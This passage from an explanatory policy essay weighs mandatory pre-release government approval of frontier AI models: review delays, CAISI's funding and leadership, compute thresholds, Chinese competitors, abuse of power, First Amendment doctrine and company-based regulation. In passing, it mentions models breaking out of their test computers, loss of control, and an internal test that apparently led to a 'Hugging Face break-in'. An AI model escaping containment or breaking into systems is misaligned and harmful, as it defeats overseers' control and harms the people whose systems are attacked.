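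How much a delay harms society overall is also uncertain, even if the company knows exactly how much money it loses each day. Some of its customers will use a rival's model in the meantime, so part of the company's loss is the rival's gain. But a hospital that has to wait may lose benefits worth much more than it would have paid for the model. The delay will be shorter than the review if reviewers work while the company is still running its own tests.

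Comparing averages may also undervalue the review. People buy fire insurance even though it costs more than their average loss, because a fire could ruin them. A country could reasonably pay more than $50 million to avoid a $50 million average loss if that loss came from a small chance of mass death.

An agency could estimate how much its reviews reduce the risk by planting weaknesses in test models and counting how many its reviewers find. If they found half, the assumption that a review halves the risk would be more plausible, but it would still be unproven because real attackers may exploit kinds of weaknesses that nobody thought to plant. No similar experiment can measure the chance of a disaster, and a tenfold error in that chance is enough to reverse the answer.

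## What are the reasons against requiring approval?

Even if a perfect review of each model would be worth the delay, a real agency might review models slowly or badly. It might favor large companies, and it would have little control over foreign ones. Officials could use its reviews to punish a company they disliked, and American courts might find that requiring approval restricted free speech.

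### Useful models would arrive later

A 60-day review is long for this industry. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into an index of general capability. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on this index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A company could submit the top-ranked model for review and lose the lead to a rival before the review ended.

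But if every company has to wait 60 days, they stay in the same order, and customers use slightly older models. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks apart in spring 2026, and Epoch AI scores them at 156.2 and 158.6. With a uniform wait, customers would typically be behind by about the difference between those two models.

Waiting for approval could be especially harmful to people who defend computer networks. A new model that finds software flaws gives them a head start on repairing those flaws, which lasts until attackers have a comparable model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which attackers can run without any filter, have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If the lag is similar for hacking, a 60-day review would use up half of the defenders' head start.

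Staged access is a good answer to this, because defenders who got the model on the first day of the review would keep their whole four months. However, somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender. A large electric utility would probably qualify, but a volunteer who maintains a free program that thousands of companies use might not.

Reviewers can also start work before the company finishes the model, and Third Way wants evaluations to run throughout development. If reviewers completed 45 days of work during training and testing, the company would wait only 15 more days. Early review would work well for containment but less well for the virology filter, which the company might not finish until the last week.

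Changing the rules could take longer than reviewing a model. Mark and Scher, who support approval, list the usual steps for a major federal rule: up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 days for a final review. These steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. At the recent pace, the lead would change hands about four times in that period. Congress could exempt the agency from White House review, as Mark and Scher recommend. It could also waive public comment, but outsiders would then lose the chance to catch mistakes.

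### The regulator may not know enough

An article from the Cato Institute calls existing government institutions "poorly equipped to evaluate" the risks of frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that more money would not solve the problem soon, because regulators would still lack time and technical competence.

Suppose companies submit 20 models a year, two of them dangerous, and a poorly qualified agency rejects one dangerous model and three safe ones. Three of its four rejections would be mistakes. The other dangerous model would go on sale with official approval, which may persuade customers to take fewer precautions.

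CAISI, the obvious agency for this work in the United States, is small, with a budget of $15 million. Congress's last budget gave $1.85 billion to CAISI's parent agency, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The rest of CAISI's money is a loan from another government fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the UK's AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. In safety reports on their latest models, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI.

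CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also had unstable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director after four days, and his successor resigned within months. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center still had no permanent leader.

CAISI's staff may still be good at their work. Transformer describes them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But outsiders have trouble judging for themselves because CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations. In June, Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

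Supporters of approval can reply that an agency builds expertise by doing the work, and that Congress has little reason to fund a large staff of reviewers until it requires reviews. Some members of both parties support a bigger budget. FedScoop reports that Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year. Five developers could cover that by paying $20 million each, which is only 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget.

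However, Congress may assign the task without funding it. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million, because a procedural rule kept lawmakers from proposing more. IFP, a think tank, estimates that even a limited CAISI would need $26 million a year for its existing tasks, which do not include approving every frontier model. If approval became compulsory before the agency had enough reviewers, it could make the kinds of mistakes in the example. A safer law would start with one type of risk and add others as the agency showed it could find weaknesses.

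### Large companies could benefit

Requiring approval could favor large companies. If a company had to spend $5 million to get a model reviewed, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter of its revenue, and earn nothing from the model while it waited. Large companies also employ many of the experts whom officials consult, so the official tests may resemble the ones those companies already run.

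The usual reply is to exempt small developers. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a threshold based on training compute exempts them automatically, because the models that use the most computing power cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But a start-up loses the exemption when it trains a model large enough to compete with the leaders, so the threshold protects companies that are trying to catch up less than those that stay small.

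A computing threshold also exempts some very capable models. *Regulating the AI Frontier* defends the threshold partly because computing power and capability are strongly correlated for a given type of model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this correlation was strongest when developers improved their models mainly by making the initial training run larger. Developers have since found other ways to improve them, such as letting a model work longer on each answer.

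Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model with 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's regulatory threshold and about a tenth of California's. The model scored 149.7 on Epoch's capabilities index in 2026. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with special safeguards against biological misuse, scored 150.0. The similar scores don't prove that V4 Pro is as capable as GPT-5 in virology, but they are a good reason to test it.

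The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes that CAISI define frontier models by the abilities that make them dangerous. This definition would cover an efficient model with those abilities, but a small developer that built one would again have to pay for the review. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that such a rule gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A rule can't exempt every small company and still cover every dangerous model. A better solution would be for the government to pay for small companies' reviews.

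Exemptions also don't stop large companies from influencing the standard. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, discusses this danger for an industry body that writes its own rules. It proposes letting companies appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court, but a start-up would have to be able to afford lawyers to benefit.

### Foreign developers would keep going

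An American approval rule could slow American companies while Chinese companies kept developing models in China. The table compares some Chinese models with earlier American models that scored similarly on Epoch's index.

| Chinese model | Score | Similar American model | Score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 149.7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | About 8 months |
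| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.4 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.4 | 7 months |

The scores are uncertain by several points, and Epoch's average lag for open-weight models from all countries is shorter, at four months. If the American lead is between four and eight months, a 60-day review would use up a quarter to half of it.

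A company can train its next model while reviewers examine the last one, so the delay would not necessarily grow with each release. It would grow if lost sales left the company with less money for research. A review that covers only public release would let the company, and perhaps the armed forces, use the model in the meantime, so the lead in research would shrink less than the lead in products.

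Congress could also require foreign models to pass the same review before anyone sold or hosted them in the United States. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would then have to wait too, because a customer such as a bank would probably obey a ban on unapproved models. But DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 have open weights, so anyone can download them, and someone making a weapon would ignore the ban. The requirement would therefore do much more to prevent unfair competition than to prevent misuse.

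Approval might still delay the misuse of new abilities by several months, since the first model to have them would probably be American. Software companies could use that time to fix flaws. The delay would help less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and treatments usually take longer to develop.

### Officials could abuse the power

Under an approval rule with no deadline, officials could keep a model off the market by never deciding on the application. They could leave it unanswered or keep asking for more tests. A president who disliked the opinions in a model's output could therefore punish its developer without giving that as the reason. If companies could instead release models unless the government blocked them, officials would at least have to issue an order, which the company could challenge in court.

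That would make the Cato Institute's fear about "too woke" models come true. Third Way supports compulsory vetting but agrees that presidents could misuse authority over releases. It asks whether Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department influenced the June shutdown of the company's models.

Officials could also approve a dangerous model from a company they favor. AP reported in November, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials would soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry.

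Supporters of approval reply that officials already have this power without clear limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation claimed in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases using criteria it had not specified. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the testing framework it finalized the month before.

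A law could let officials refuse approval only because of specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and require them to publish their reasons. If officials invented a danger to punish a company, a court could compare their decision with how they had treated a rival's similar model.

These limits would help, but a lawsuit could easily last longer than the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead. A company may also hesitate to sue the agency that will review its next model. Automatic release after a deadline would prevent endless delay, but it would let unexamined models through. An approval law without clear criteria and court review would only make the present informal power legal.

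### Is a model protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict speech, but the courts haven't settled how it applies to AI models. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a language model's output is speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the company's chatbot was speech.

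The closest precedent is a case from the 1990s, when the government told Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, that he needed a license to publish his encryption program abroad. He sued, and the courts sided with him because programmers use source code to communicate ideas to one another. The appeals court did not extend this reasoning to object code, the version a machine runs, and its decision is no longer binding.

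Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss. It probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. It probably does protect the model's output when a person uses the model to say something, partly because readers also have a right to receive it.

Opponents of approval can answer that a model's weights and its output are inseparable. A printing press is also a machine, but a government that licensed presses would control what people could print.

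If a model is protected speech, requiring approval before release looks like a prior restraint, where the government stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts rarely allow this. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A 1-in-1,000 chance that a model causes a disaster would fall far short of that test.

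Mark and Scher expect courts to treat approval more leniently, as a licensing system. Even so, the government would have to set clear standards, decide promptly and justify any refusal, and companies would need access to a court. Secret criteria or a review with no time limit would therefore be unlawful.

The government's duty to justify a refusal would be the biggest problem, because many supporters of approval want companies to prove that their models are safe. If the evidence were inconclusive, a company might have a constitutional right to release its model.

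Courts relax these requirements for rules that don't depend on what the speech is about. A rule against models that break out of their test computers would probably qualify, since it concerns what a model does. A rule against explaining how to make a pathogen concerns the content of the model's answers, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

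Mark and Scher think that a rule on biological weapons could meet this test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban people from teaching even peaceful skills to terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher are less confident about rules on loss of control, which some judges may find too speculative.

They conclude that an approval law would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Congress would have to grant the power to require approval clearly, because the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies find such large powers in vague older laws. They consider slow rulemaking the greater obstacle. The First Amendment prediction comes from two people who favor restrictions on dangerous AI, but they also advise lawmakers to write any approval law as if models had strong protection as speech.

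### Regulating the company instead of each model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base frontier rules on the company rather than on each model. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. Officials could apply this test without deciding how to count training compute or how much a model must change before it counts as a new one.

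They mainly compare AI to banking. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking, because a model's safety depends on how the company monitors it, who can change it and what other systems it connects to.

A review of a model before release can miss dangers elsewhere in the company. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the monitoring system. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, if only one can carry out long projects and only the other knows secret biology. A regulator that supervised the whole company could examine all of these risks, as well as internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

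The company would report on its models at regular intervals and before major decisions, so it might not have to wait for approval each time. The $1 billion threshold would also spare most start-ups. But the regulator would need at least as much expertise as one that approved models, and officials with authority over a whole company would have more ways to punish it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what covered companies would have to do. The options range from publishing information, to hiring outside auditors, to the kind of licensing and constant inspection that nuclear plants face. So a company-based law could still require approval for the riskiest decisions.

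If the law required only good procedures, the imagined company could comply and still release its model with the weak virology filter. In 2026, ARI similarly complained that no existing law required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks.

Some companies might try to avoid the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, since banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

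Ball and Ramakrishnan are much less confident about dangerous models from smaller developers. If training becomes cheap enough, a company that spends $50 million a year could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, and publish its weights. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for such models. They recommend stronger defenses for critical infrastructure, and doubt that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would work without close cooperation between countries. A rule that covered every dangerous model, whatever its developer's size, would at least apply to the $50 million company, provided somebody tested the model before the company published its weights.
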